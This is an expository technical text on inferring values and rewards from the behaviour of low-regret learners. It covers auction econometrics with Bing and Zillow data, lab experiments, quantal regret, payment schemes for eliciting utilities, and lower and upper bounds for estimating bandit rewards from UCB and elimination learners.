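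In a bandit problem, a limit on regret gives only an upper bound on the gap between the arms' rewards. In an auction, a bidder can buy more or fewer wins at known prices, so if it does neither, its value for a win must lie between those prices.

### Picking one value

An observer often wants a single value. The usual choice, which Hartline (2026) presents in the review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, is the value with the smallest regret in the rationalizable set. In the example, the two limits meet at a value of 0.72 and a regret of −0.024. The regret is negative because the bidder did better than either fixed bid, which it could do by varying its bids to suit the rounds. If it had made the same bid throughout, that bid would have been one of the alternatives, so its regret could not have been negative, and every value from 0.60 to 0.80 would have tied at zero.

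Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, note that the inferred regret is a lower bound on the actual regret, because the estimated value is the one that minimises the bidder's regret. They studied estate agents bidding for advertising space on the property website Zillow, which offered them a tool that recommended bids. Of the agents who ignored the tool, about half had more regret than they would have had with the recommended bids. This comparison is less certain than the lower bound, because it also depends on the estimated value. For example, if the recommended bids would have won more often, overestimating an agent's value makes the tool look better than it was. Many of the agents also had small budgets, and Jalaly and colleagues warn that a bid limited by a budget may be poor evidence of the agent's value.

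Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertising accounts, all from one industry, that changed their bids up to several times an hour and so probably used bidding software. Each account contained many listings, which are advertisements with their own bids. To compare listings of different sizes, the researchers minimised relative regret, which is regret as a fraction of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

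In a typical account, the average bid was about 60% of the inferred value. Almost 30% of the listings had a relative regret of practically zero or below. The rest had relative regrets spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the bidder was still learning. Bids tended to be a slightly smaller fraction of the inferred value for listings with more regret.

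Nobody outside the advertisers knew their true values, so the Bing data can't show whether these estimates are right. The 60% figure also depends on using relative regret. Jalaly and colleagues object that this measure favours larger values, because it divides regret by earnings, which rise with the value. If relative regret inflated the inferred values, the advertisers were bidding closer to their true values than the figure suggests.

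The amount of data was less of a problem. Bing runs too many auctions to replay them all, so the observer samples N of them. If small changes in a bid have proportionally small effects, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. The equilibrium-based method has an error of order N^(−1/3), which is about 2.4 times smaller for a million auctions. The more serious drawback of the weaker assumption is that the interval of possible values stays wide unless the bidder's regret is low, however many auctions the observer samples.

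### Swap regret and missing information

One way to narrow the interval is to assume that the bidder has low swap regret, not just low ordinary regret. Ordinary regret compares the bidder's earnings with those of one fixed bid. Swap regret compares them with those of the best rule for replacing each of the bidder's bids with another, such as "whenever you bid 3, bid 5 instead, and whenever you bid 4, bid 2". Using one replacement for every bid is a special case, so low swap regret implies low ordinary regret. Hartline concludes that the rationalizable set for low swap regret lies inside the one for low ordinary regret.

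Suppose the bidder in the example used one bid in half the rounds and another in the rest. Each alternative bid would have changed its number of wins by the same amount in both halves, but prices differed. In the first half, the higher bid would have cost 0.72 per extra win, and the lower bid would have saved 0.55 per lost win. In the second half, the figures were 0.88 and 0.65. These average to the 0.80 and 0.60 found before. If the bidder has no swap regret, its value must satisfy both pairs of limits, so it lies between 0.65 and 0.72. This narrower interval depends on the stronger assumption of no swap regret. Some common low-regret algorithms do not guarantee low swap regret, although Hartline describes a general way to convert them into algorithms that do.

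Sometimes the observer sees only the outcome of the bid the bidder made, so it can't compute what other bids would have earned. According to Hartline, similar inference is still possible if the bidder keeps trying all its options and the observer knows the probability of each choice. The observer divides each outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it. If the bidder picks the higher bid with probability 0.05, each win with that bid counts as 20 wins. On average, the total equals the number of wins the bid would have produced if used every time. The estimate is noisy when the probability is small, so the limits on the bidder's value are statistical rather than exact.

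This version has a proposed use in competition policy, where an auditor could check whether a seller's pricing algorithm behaves competitively by testing it for low swap regret, without inspecting its code. The number of rounds in the test Hartline describes grows with the inverse square of the smallest choice probability, so a seller that explores each price half as often takes four times as long to audit. Because the auditor does not know the seller's costs, it infers the costs that would make the seller's regret lowest. In simulations by Hartline and two colleagues, some sellers that had settled on inflated prices passed the test because this method overestimated their costs, which made their prices look competitive.

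### How well the method works on people

Checking the estimates requires bidders whose values the observer knows. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, recruited 120 people and divided them into 24 groups of five. The members of each group played advertisers in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and could change their bids at any time. They competed for five ad positions, whose chances of receiving a click ranged from 2% to 38%. Each person had a randomly assigned value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click, and earned real money in proportion to their final balance.

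Half the groups used GSP, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), which sets prices so that bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. Within each half, some groups were told their values and others had to work them out from their earnings.

The players changed their bids more and more often, even under VCG with known values, where the best bid never changes. Their regret still fell over time, and over the last 750 auctions the average loss in each condition was between about 10% and 20% of what the best fixed bids would have earned. Players with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. A player with a low value does best by accepting a poor position at a low price, but these players kept overbidding for better ones. The values were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to who received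 them.

The gap may be smaller in a real market. Jalaly and colleagues point out that the participants were paid to stay, whereas a frustrated advertiser can leave, and many of Zillow's bidders left quickly. The percentages also exaggerate the low-value players' losses, because those players had less to earn.

Nisan and Noti then estimated the values from the last 750 auctions as if they did not know them. They compared minimum regret with standard methods that assume equilibrium, a state in which every bidder is making its best response to the others. Under VCG, the standard estimate is the player's average bid. Its root-mean-square error was 23.38% of the true value, against 23.37% for minimum regret. Under GSP, minimum regret had an error of 25.51%, and two equilibrium-based methods had errors of 28.94% and 30.60%. Only the difference between minimum regret and the worse of these two methods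 was statistically significant at the 5% level. Dropping the equilibrium assumption therefore did not make the estimates less accurate, but none of the methods was accurate.

The errors were largest for the players who had learned worst. Under VCG, the minimum-regret estimate was off by around 40% for the lowest-value players and around 13% for the highest. Under GSP, its estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the truth, or about 29 coins instead of 21, because overbidding by a player with a value of 21 looks like sensible bidding by a player with a value of 29. The rationalizable set does contain the true value of 21, paired with the player's true, high regret. The error comes from picking the pair with the lowest regret.

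### Using the whole regret curve

In a companion paper, Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, replace the minimum with a weighted average over all candidate values:

v̂ = [sum of v × e^(−λ × regret(v))] / [sum of e^(−λ × regret(v))].

Here regret(v) is the average regret the player would have had if its value were v, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls as regret rises. If λ is zero, the data have no effect, and if λ is very large, the formula returns the minimum-regret value. As a rule of thumb, Nisan and Noti set λ to 1 divided by the smallest loss a player would care about, which they take to be about 3% of a typical payoff.

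The average helps when regret rises more steeply on one side of its minimum than on the other. Nisan and Noti illustrate this with a two-player game where the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. Up earns the first player an unknown amount x against Left and nothing against Right. Down earns 9 against Left and 10 against Right. In one session the second player chose Left 68% of the time, and the first player chose Up only 11% of the time. The equilibrium estimate of x is about 13.7, the value at which always playing Up would earn as much as always playing Down. The whole number that minimizes regret is 13.

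The first player's regret would be 0.33 if x were 10 but about 2.1 if x were 17, because a player who could earn 17 from Up should have played it far more often. This makes low values of x much more plausible than high ones. With λ = 3, the weighted average is 10.2, close to the true value of 10. For the low-value bidders in the auctions, regret likewise rises more slowly below the minimum than above it, so the average corrects some of the overestimation.

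The following table gives typical errors over all 1,500 auctions. As a benchmark, the last row gives the error from guessing 30.5 coins for everybody, the middle of the range of 1 to 60 that the regret methods searched.

| Method | Error under VCG (coins) | Error under GSP (coins) | GSP estimates within 6 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium-based | 6.5 | 9.7 and 9.9 | 48% and 42% |
| Minimum relative regret | 7.2 | 11.1 | 43% |
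| Minimum regret | 6.3 | 8.0 | 57% |
| Quantal regret | 4.2 | 5.1 | 82% |
| 30.5 coins for everybody | 8.8 | 8.8 | 40% |

Under GSP, the equilibrium-based methods and minimum relative regret have larger errors than the constant guess, and ordinary minimum regret is only slightly more accurate than the guess. These methods may still rank the bidders usefully, which a constant guess cannot do. The poor result for relative regret is a further reason to doubt the 60% figure from Bing. Quantal regret is clearly more accurate than the guess, and it remained more accurate than the other methods for a wide range of λ.

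It also did better in 108 sessions of two-person games, with a typical error of 2.29, compared with 3.25 for minimum regret and 3.41 for equilibrium. The one exception was in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. An observer can combine the evidence from both players in these games, and minimum regret then had the lower error, 1.66 compared with 1.94.

The improvement requires an assumption about behaviour beyond low regret. The formula minimises expected squared error if the probability of a sequence of actions falls exponentially with its regret. The derivation also assumes that the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for every value, which Nisan and Noti admit is not realistic. The method works without knowledge of the learning algorithm, but it depends on λ and on the range of values the observer considers possible.

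### Predicting bids after the market changes

A platform may care more about what bidders will do next than about their values. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, compared machine-learning methods that extrapolate from past bids with econometric methods that use the clicks and costs other bids would have brought. The machine-learning methods were useful while conditions stayed the same, but their errors became large when the market changed. The econometric methods then predicted better, both one step ahead and over a series of future bids. Adding the economic data to the machine-learning methods also improved their predictions.

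The worked example suggests why. Suppose a rival leaves, the payment for the higher bid falls from 0.44 to 0.40 per round, and everything else stays the same. Each extra win now costs about 0.67, so a bidder with a value of 0.72 should raise its bid, although its past bids give no sign of a change. This prediction depends on a good estimate of the value. The zero-regret interval of 0.60 to 0.80 is too wide to predict whether the bidder will raise its bid, because it contains values on both sides of 0.67.

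An observer can also try to predict an agent's responses without estimating its value. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) judges a prediction method by the regret its predictions would have under the agent's true value. This measure resembles the best-response error of Abdel Sadek and colleagues because a wrong prediction matters only if acting on it would lower the agent's utility.

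### Paying players to reveal their preferences

In an auction, an observer can measure a bidder's unknown value against known prices. A bandit problem has no prices, but an observer who can pay the demonstrator can add them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such payments are enough to learn the utilities of low-regret players in an unknown game, without knowing their algorithms.

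We cannot infer an agent's values simply by raising the payment for the worse action until the agent switches to it, because a learner responds to its whole history. An agent that has been doing well may have strongly negative regret, and can then behave in almost any way for a long time before its regret becomes positive. During that time, its choices are not reliable evidence about the current payment.

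Zhang and colleagues instead let the observer play a game against the agent. The agent tries to maximise its utility plus payment, and the observer adjusts the payments to minimise the same sum. Each payment must be between 0 and 2, and the payments must average 1 across the actions. The observer starts by offering 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions the agent favoured and raises the others to restore the average. The observer needs to see only the agent's choices.

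In the running example, where the arms have mean rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, the agent at first prefers arm 1, whose mean reward plus payment is 1.75, against 1.25 for arm 2. Over a million rounds, each pull of arm 1 lowers its payment by about 0.0007 and raises that of arm 2 by the same amount. When the payments reach 0.75 and 1.25, both arms give a total of 1.50. If the payments move past these values, arm 2 becomes the better choice, and a low-regret agent has to shift towards it, which pushes the payments back. The average payments therefore settle near 0.75 and 1.25, and their difference of 0.50 is the gap between the arms' mean rewards.

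The proof uses a standard fact about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss: if both sides have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Here the observer's equilibrium payments make all actions equally attractive, since the agent would otherwise exploit whichever action had the highest total. If the agent's regret is at most C√T and it has m actions, the observer learns every difference in utility to within about ε after a number of rounds of order

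(m³ + C²m²) / ε².

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No method can guarantee an error of ε in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, because an agent that acts on slightly wrong utilities can still stay within its regret limit.

Payments work where passive observation fails because they change which actions give low regret. Once the extra payment for action 2 exceeds the gap, an agent that always takes action 1 loses something in every round, so it can't keep doing that indefinitely and still have low regret. In effect, the observer tests the agent on a series of problems that differ in known ways.

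The payments stay balanced only if the agent pulls both arms about equally often, whereas UCB on its own would pull the worse arm about 110 times in a million rounds. The observer pays an average of about 1 per round for this information, twice what the arms themselves yield when pulled equally often. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some games the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds that learning takes.

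The guarantee also requires low regret when rewards change in response to the agent's behaviour. This excludes the four bandit algorithms discussed earlier, whose guarantees assume that each arm's reward distribution stays fixed. Successive elimination, for example, would never return to an arm it had dropped, however much the observer offered. Hartline shows that any deterministic algorithm, including UCB, can suffer large regret when payoffs react to its choices. Multiplicative weights is one suitable algorithm. It picks actions at random and shifts probability towards those that have earned more.

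With several players, the observer must also control the others' actions while it studies one player. It sends each of the others a private signal naming an action and pays them 2 for following it, which is enough to make following it their best choice. It then runs the single-player procedure on the remaining player, and repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of combinations of all players' actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players and reaches 1,024 for ten players with two actions each.

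As in a bandit problem, even unlimited payments can't reveal the common level of a player's rewards. In a game, that level includes whatever the player gains or loses from other players' actions regardless of its own. For example, an observer could predict exactly how a factory's neighbour will behave without knowing how much the smoke bothers them.

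## How exploration limits every estimator

An observer who can't pay the demonstrator to explore must rely on the exploration the demonstrator chose to do. Knowing the learning algorithm helps the observer estimate an arm's mean reward, but the number of times the demonstrator pulled that arm limits how accurate the estimate can be. Guo and colleagues prove this limit for rewards that are either 0 or 1 and arms whose means all lie between 1/4 and 3/4. It holds for any learning algorithm, even if the observer knows every detail of the algorithm and the best arm's mean.

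Take any such bandit problem M and one of its inferior arms, and let E[n] be the expected number of times the demonstrator pulls that arm in M. Then there is a second problem M′, which differs from M only in that arm's mean, such that every estimator of the mean has an expected error of at least

(1/16) × min(1/√E[n], 1)

in at least one of the two problems.

The theorem compares two problems because no such bound can hold for one problem alone. An observer that always answers 0.25 makes no error if the mean happens to be 0.25, but is wrong in M′.

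### Two problems that look alike

Guo and colleagues build M′ by shifting the arm's mean by a small amount ε, up if the mean is at most 1/2 and down otherwise, so that it stays between 1/4 and 3/4. The proof then has three steps.

The first step links the observer's error to how well it can tell M from M′. The distances from any estimate to the two possible means add up to at least ε, by the same triangle inequality that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use. Let V be the total variation distance between the action sequences in the two problems, which is the largest difference between an event's probability in M and its probability in M′. V is 0 if the sequences have the same distribution in both problems and 1 if an observer can always tell the problems apart. The larger of the two expected errors is then at least (ε/2) × (1 − V).

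The second step limits V, using an inequality from Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*:

V ≤ √(E[n] × D / 2).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's reward distributions in M and M′. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means in the permitted range, D is at most (16/3)ε², so V is at most ε√(8E[n]/3).

A larger shift ε increases the error from confusing the problems but also makes them easier to tell apart. Guo and colleagues set ε to about 0.31/√E[n], which keeps V at or below 1/2. The error is then at least ε/4, or about 0.077/√E[n]. The constant in the theorem is slightly smaller, at 1/16, because the theorem also covers arms with fewer than 1.5 expected pulls.

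The same steps work for the Gaussian rewards of the running example. There D is ε²/2, a shift of 1/√E[n] keeps V at or below 1/2, and the error is at least

1 / (4√E[n]).

UCB pulls arm 2 about 110 times in a million rounds, so the shift is about 0.095. The observer has to decide whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.595. If both were equally likely, the observer would guess correctly at most 75% of the time, even after watching all million actions. Its expected error in estimating the gap is at least 0.024 in one of the two cases, about 5% of the gap.

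The published proof has a minor flaw. If the inferior arm's mean is at most 1/2 and its gap is smaller than ε, the upward shift makes it the best arm. The best arm's mean then differs between M and M′, so an observer who knows that mean can immediately tell the problems apart. This can happen only when the demonstrator has rarely pulled the arm (fewer than about ten times for a gap of 0.1). Shifting the arm's mean down instead fixes the proof, and the constant of 1/16 still holds if the expected number of pulls is at least six.

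### Why the actions reveal no more than the rewards

The inequality in the second step is closely related to the one from Garivier and colleagues that led to the lower bound on the gap. Their proof shows why it holds for every algorithm.

We first consider an observer who sees the actions, the rewards and any random numbers the algorithm draws. Given the same history, the algorithm chooses its next arm by the same rule in M and M′, so the choice is no evidence about which problem it is running on. The reward that follows is evidence only if it comes from the altered arm. Each such reward adds D to the divergence between the complete records from M and M′, so the total is E[n] × D.

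An observer may see only the actions, which the demonstrator computed from the rewards and from random numbers independent of the arms' means. By the data-processing inequality, discarding or transforming data can't increase the divergence between two distributions. An observer could therefore have inferred from the rewards anything it can infer about the means from the actions.

Guo and colleagues note that their bound is the same for an observer who sees the rewards. So it reflects the noise in the rewards but not any error added by hiding them. In the running example, an observer who averaged the 110 rewards from arm 2 would typically misjudge that arm's mean by about 0.08, roughly three times the bound.

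The argument requires that the demonstrator learn about the arm from its rewards. A demonstrator who already knew the gap could signal it with a single pull, for example by first trying arm 2 in round 500 to indicate a gap of 0.500. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because such a demonstrator would behave differently in M and M′ before receiving any reward. The bound is therefore less certain to hold for a person choosing films, who may have read the reviews, than for a program that starts with no information about the rewards.

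The theorem also doesn't limit how precisely an observer can infer the demonstrator's internal estimates. Petriconi and colleagues cite this as an advantage of inferring those estimates, since the demonstrator doesn't have to explore more than it otherwise would.

### A demonstrator that wastes less teaches less

With two arms, E[n] equals E[R]/Δ, where E[R] is the expected regret, so the bound becomes

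(1/16) × min(√(Δ / E[R]), 1).

The observer thus learns from the demonstrator's losses. Halving the smallest possible error requires the demonstrator to lose four times as much reward. For a given regret, a large gap is harder to estimate than a small one, because each pull of a bad arm loses more reward and the same total loss allows fewer pulls. With more than two arms, the formula still gives a valid lower bound for each arm, but a weaker one, since the demonstrator may have incurred most of its regret on other arms.

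Guo and colleagues checked the relation in simulations with two Gaussian arms and UCB learners at two levels of extra exploration. The learner that explored more had higher regret, and the observer estimated its rewards more accurately. On a log-log plot of squared error against regret, the results for both learners fell on nearly the same line, with a slope close to −1, so doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error.

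The same conflict arises for experimenters who see every reward. In a clinical trial, an algorithm that quickly moves patients to the better treatment leaves few observations of the other one, so the trial measures the difference between them poorly. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, characterise the designs that cannot improve on either aim without doing worse on the other. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, extend this to experiments that combine several actions at once, such as a set of changes to a video platform. For the simplest case, with two actions to compare, they prove that

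(estimation error) × √(regret)

cannot stay below a certain constant on every problem, whatever the algorithm and the estimator.

Their own algorithms add random choices to an ordinary learning rule. In one, the probability of a random choice in round t is 1/(2t^α), where the experimenter picks α. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the number of random choices in a million rounds from about 1,000 to about 21,000 and reduces the estimation error roughly fivefold. An experimenter can decide that the extra accuracy is worth the lost reward. An observer usually can't control how much the demonstrator explores, and the demonstrator has no reason of its own to explore more for the observer's benefit.

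### The price of logarithmic regret

For the best learning algorithms, the bound falls very slowly. They pull inferior arms a number of times that grows in proportion to log T, so the smallest possible error shrinks only as 1/√(log T). Halving the error requires log T to quadruple, which raises the number of rounds from T to T⁴. In the running example, the error is 0.024 after a million rounds, and halving it to 0.012 takes 10²⁴ rounds, or about 32 million years at a billion rounds per second.

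Much of what the observer can learn comes early. Garivier and colleagues prove that if a strategy pulls the best arm at least as often as random choice would on every problem, it has to try all the arms about equally often until it has enough data to notice a difference. With a gap of 0.01, for example, such a strategy pulls the worse of two arms in at least a quarter of its first 2,500 rounds on average. In the running example, where the gap is much larger, UCB makes about 90 of its 110 pulls of arm 2 in the first 10,000 rounds. The remaining 990,000 rounds lower the bound by less than a tenth.

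Petriconi and colleagues point out that the error can fall as a power of T only if somebody deliberately increases the demonstrator's exploration. Guo and colleagues do this by replacing log T in the confidence width with (T^α − 1)/α, which grows faster and approaches log T as α goes to zero. A larger α here means more exploration, the reverse of the α above. The table below applies the Gaussian bound to UCB in the running example, ignoring noise in the pull counts. The regret is half the number of pulls.

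| Confidence width | Pulls of arm 2 in 10⁶ rounds | Smallest error | Pulls of arm 2 in 10¹² rounds | Smallest error | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (log T) | 110 | 0.024 | 220 | 0.017 | T⁴ |
| α = 0.15 | 360 | 0.013 | 3,300 | 0.004 | about 10,000 × T |
| α = 0.25 | 920 | 0.008 | 32,000 | 0.001 | about 256 × T |

After a trillion rounds, the widest setting reduces the smallest possible error to about a twelfth of its usual value but raises regret to about 145 times its usual value.

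An observer can get more pulls in fewer rounds by watching several learners. The divergences from independent records add up, so four UCB learners that each play the same problem for a million rounds provide as many pulls of arm 2 as one learner that plays for 10²⁴ rounds. Their combined regret is about 220, the same as the single learner's. The relation between regret and error is unchanged, but the observer no longer has to wait for the logarithm of the number of rounds to grow. This works for repeated runs of a laboratory program on the same batteries, but not for film viewers with different tastes, because each viewer faces a different problem.

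### Exploration is necessary but not sufficient

Guo and colleagues call more exploration "both necessary and sufficient" for efficient reward estimation, but the theorem establishes only that it is necessary. It is sufficient for the UCB and successive-elimination learners they study, but not for explore-then-commit, their counterexample. In the running example, explore-then-commit pulls arm 2 about 5,000 times, so the lower bound on the error is only 0.0035. Yet when the gap may be either 0.1 or 0.5, an observer can't avoid an error of about 0.2, nearly sixty times as large, because almost nothing the demonstrator learns about arm 2 affects its actions.

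At the other extreme, one could design a demonstrator to pass on nearly everything it learns. It could average its rewards from arm 2, then encode the average in the timing of one extra pull. With most of a million rounds to choose from, the code's rounding error could be far smaller than the sampling error in the average. An observer who knew the code would estimate the arm's mean reward about as well as one who had seen the rewards, but the extra pull would look arbitrary to anyone else.

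How close an observer can get to the bound therefore depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into actions and whether the observer knows how it does so. Without that knowledge, no single estimator is consistent for every low-regret demonstrator, so none can come close to the bound for all of them. For UCB and successive elimination, whose stopping and switching points depend directly on the gap, estimators that use the algorithm's rules come within a logarithmic factor of the bound.

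## Estimators for elimination and upper-confidence-bound learners

A learner that adapts its exploration to its rewards stops pulling an inferior arm once that arm's average reward has fallen far enough behind. The required gap depends on the confidence width, which an observer who knows the formula can compute from the pull counts. Guo and colleagues use this to build two estimators, one for successive elimination and one for UCB. Each finds a moment when the learner switched away from an arm and infers the gap between the averages at that moment.

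### Successive elimination

The observer takes the most-pulled arm to be the best. For every other arm, it finds the round in which the demonstrator last pulled that arm, which Guo and colleagues call the switching round. It computes the confidence width from the arm's pull count in that round and estimates the gap as twice that width.

To see why this works, suppose there are two arms, and let D(n) be the lead of arm 1's average over arm 2's after n pulls of each. Both arms then have the same width C(n), and the algorithm drops arm 2 as soon as D(n) is at least 2C(n). If the record shows n pulls of arm 2, then arm 2 survived the comparison after n − 1 pulls and failed it after n, so

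D(n − 1) < 2C(n − 1) and D(n) ≥ 2C(n).

One more reward from each arm hardly changes the lead, and the two widths are almost equal, so D(n) must be close to 2C(n).

In the running example, elimination pulls arm 2 about 442 times. The width is then 0.25, so the estimated gap is 0.5. Arm 2 is still active after 441 pulls, so the estimated gap at that point is below 0.5006. It is eliminated one pull later, so the estimated gap has by then reached at least 0.5001. A new reward from each arm typically moves the estimated gap by about 0.003, so the observer knows the demonstrator's estimate to within about 1%.

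After 442 pulls of each arm, the demonstrator's internal estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, and the pull count varies with that estimate. In about two runs out of three, the count is between roughly 320 and 550, which gives estimates between 0.45 and 0.59. Almost all of the observer's error therefore comes from the demonstrator's sampling error.

The formula depends on nothing but the pull count and T:

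2 × √(2 log T / n) = √8 × √(log T / n).

This is the pull-count estimator that Guo and colleagues reject as inconsistent, with its constant C₀ set to √8. So for an elimination learner, the observer gains only the right constant from knowing the algorithm.

### UCB

A UCB learner never permanently eliminates an arm, so its last pull of the inferior arm might come at the end of the record. No later choice would then show that the best arm had regained the higher sum of average and width. Guo and colleagues therefore define the switching round as the last pull of the inferior arm before the final pull of the best arm. They estimate the gap as the inferior arm's width minus the best arm's width in that round.

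Again, one inequality comes from before the switch and one from after it. When the learner pulls arm 2, arm 2 has the higher sum, so

average(1) − average(2) ≤ C(2) − C(1).

When the learner next pulls arm 1, arm 1 has the higher sum, so

average(1) − average(2) ≥ C(2) − C(1).

Between these two moments the learner has received one reward from arm 2 and none from arm 1. The averages and widths have barely changed, so the difference in averages must be close to the difference in widths.

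Without noise, the last pull of arm 2 in the running example would be its 109th, at about round 819,000. Just before that pull, arm 2's width is 0.506 and arm 1's is 0.006, so the difference in averages is at most 0.500. After the pull, arm 2's width is 0.503, so the difference is at least 0.498. The demonstrator switches between the arms many times, and each switch gives a pair of inequalities like this. The last pair is the most useful because arm 2's average then includes the most rewards.

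Subtracting arm 1's width makes little difference by this stage because the width is so small, but it matters in short records. After 1,000 rounds, a UCB learner with a gap of 0.5 has pulled arm 2 about 36 times, and the widths are 0.62 for arm 2 and 0.12 for arm 1. Estimating the gap from arm 2's pull count alone, with the constant √2 that is correct in the long run, gives 0.62. Subtracting arm 1's width corrects this to 0.50. Guo and colleagues compared their estimator with the pull-count estimator only on records of 500 to 1,000 rounds, where this correction is largest, so we can't tell from their comparison how the two would differ in long records.

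### The guarantee

For rewards between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues prove that both estimators satisfy

expected error ≤ C × √(log(E[n] × √K) / E[n]),

where E[n] is the expected number of pulls of the inferior arm, K is the number of arms, and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Apart from C and the logarithm, this matches the lower bound that holds for every estimator. The record must also be long enough for the most-pulled arm to be almost certainly the best one. With the usual confidence width, the theorem requires T to be at least 64 log T times the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior arms, which is about 1,940 rounds for a single gap of 0.5.

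The number of arms has little effect on the bound. Going from 100 arms to 400 adds only 0.7 to the logarithm. The number appears in the bound because elimination compares each arm with the surviving arm that has the highest average, and when there are many arms, that may be a mediocre one whose rewards have been high by chance. The proof therefore has to control the averages of all the surviving arms at once.

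The inequalities keep the estimated gap within roughly 1/n of the demonstrator's internal estimate, so the hard part of the proof is bounding the error of the internal estimate. This is hard because the number of pulls depends on the rewards, which biases the averages. A standard bound for averages of independent rewards would be enough if the demonstrator had fixed the number of pulls in advance.

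Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) explain how the bias arises in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. If an arm's first rewards are unusually high, the learner pulls it more often and its average falls back towards its true mean, but if they are unusually low, the learner pulls it less often and its average stays low. In their simplest case, a learner tries each of two arms once and then pulls the arm with the higher reward again, choosing arm 1 if they tie. Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1, with means of 0.75 for arm 1 and 0.25 for arm 2. The learner pulls arm 2 again only if arm 2's first reward was 1 and arm 1's was 0, and that pull lowers arm 2's average from 1 to 0.625 in expectation. If arm 2's first reward was 0, the learner doesn't pull it again and its average stays at 0. Arm 2's expected average is therefore about 0.227, below its true mean of 0.25.

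The direction of the bias can change if the rewards also determine when somebody looks at the average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that stopping an experiment when an arm looks good makes its average too high. They also prove a formula that covers both effects:

bias of an arm's average = −(covariance of the average and the pull count) / (expected pull count).

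In the running example, a low average for arm 2 or a high one for arm 1 brings the elimination forward. By the formula, arm 2's average is then about 0.01 too low and arm 1's about 0.01 too high, so the estimated gap averages about 0.52 rather than 0.50, a small bias beside the standard error of 0.07. UCB is harder to analyse because its switching round depends on later events, since a pull can't be identified as the last one until the record ends.

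To avoid calculating the bias, Guo and colleagues treat each arm's rewards as a tape fixed in advance, with each pull revealing the next entry. They show that, with high probability, the average of the first n entries is close to the true mean for every relevant n at the same time. The bound therefore holds wherever the learner stops on the tape, regardless of how the rewards determine the switching round. The logarithm in the theorem arises because the bound must cover every relevant n.

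This argument still requires that the learner has not stopped after only a few entries. For UCB, Guo and colleagues must also show this for the best arm, because the estimate uses that arm's average in the switching round. They describe their bound on the best arm's pull count as apparently the first of its kind. Its constants are very loose. For a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, the proof guarantees only that UCB pulls the inferior arm between about 7 and 1,770 times, and the guaranteed minimum for the best arm is less than one pull. The theorem therefore shows how quickly the error shrinks but gives little information about its size in any given record.

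### How the error depends on exploration

Guo and colleagues use a parameter α to increase exploration. The estimators are consistent even when α is zero, which gives the ordinary versions of both algorithms. When α is positive, the confidence width is √(2(T^α − 1) / (α n)), regret grows as T^α, and the error shrinks roughly as T^(−α/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. The table gives values for a million rounds of the running example. The typical error is the standard error, at the switching round, of the demonstrator's estimate of the gap.

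| Learner | α | Pulls of arm 2 | Regret | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0 | 442 | 221 | 0.067 |
| Elimination | 0.15 | 1,480 | 740 | 0.037 |
| Elimination | 0.25 | 3,920 | 1,960 | 0.023 |
| UCB | 0 | 110 | 55 | 0.095 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 360 | 180 | 0.053 |
| UCB | 0.25 | 920 | 460 | 0.033 |

For the same regret, the observer's estimate is more accurate with UCB than with elimination. With α = 0.15, UCB has both lower regret and a smaller error than ordinary elimination. When elimination drops arm 2, it has pulled both arms equally often, so their averages are equally noisy. Its estimate of arm 1's mean later becomes almost exact, but with only one arm left, this no longer affects its actions. UCB's estimate of arm 1's mean is already accurate at its last switch, so nearly all the observer's error comes from arm 2.

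With the usual width, the relative error depends on the number of rounds but not on the gap. It is about 1/(2√log T) for elimination and 1/√(2 log T) for UCB, or 13% and 19% after a million rounds. The learner pulls worse arms less often, so the absolute error grows in proportion to the gap.

### Experiments

Guo and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated learners with α set to 0.15 or 0.25. In the two-arm simulations with UCB, they used 100 runs for each of several record lengths between 500 and 5,000 rounds, and found that doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error. They got similar results from 250 runs with elimination. In a four-arm version with means of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and a variance of 1/4, the estimates were least accurate for the arms with the lowest means.

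The estimators evidently work under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. For a gap of 0.5, the theorem requires about 4,300 rounds when α is 0.15 and about 9,000 when it is 0.25, and most of the records were shorter than that. The rewards were also Gaussian, while the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

Another test is less informative. Guo and colleagues let the gap shrink as the record grew, and found that the error fell faster when the gap shrank faster. In the more extreme case the gap was 1/√T, which is 0.014 at 5,000 rounds. Even if the learner split its pulls evenly between the arms, the standard error of the difference in average rewards would be 0.028, twice the gap. An observer who always estimated the gap as zero would be off by only 0.014, so a small error here is not evidence that the estimator got any information from the actions.

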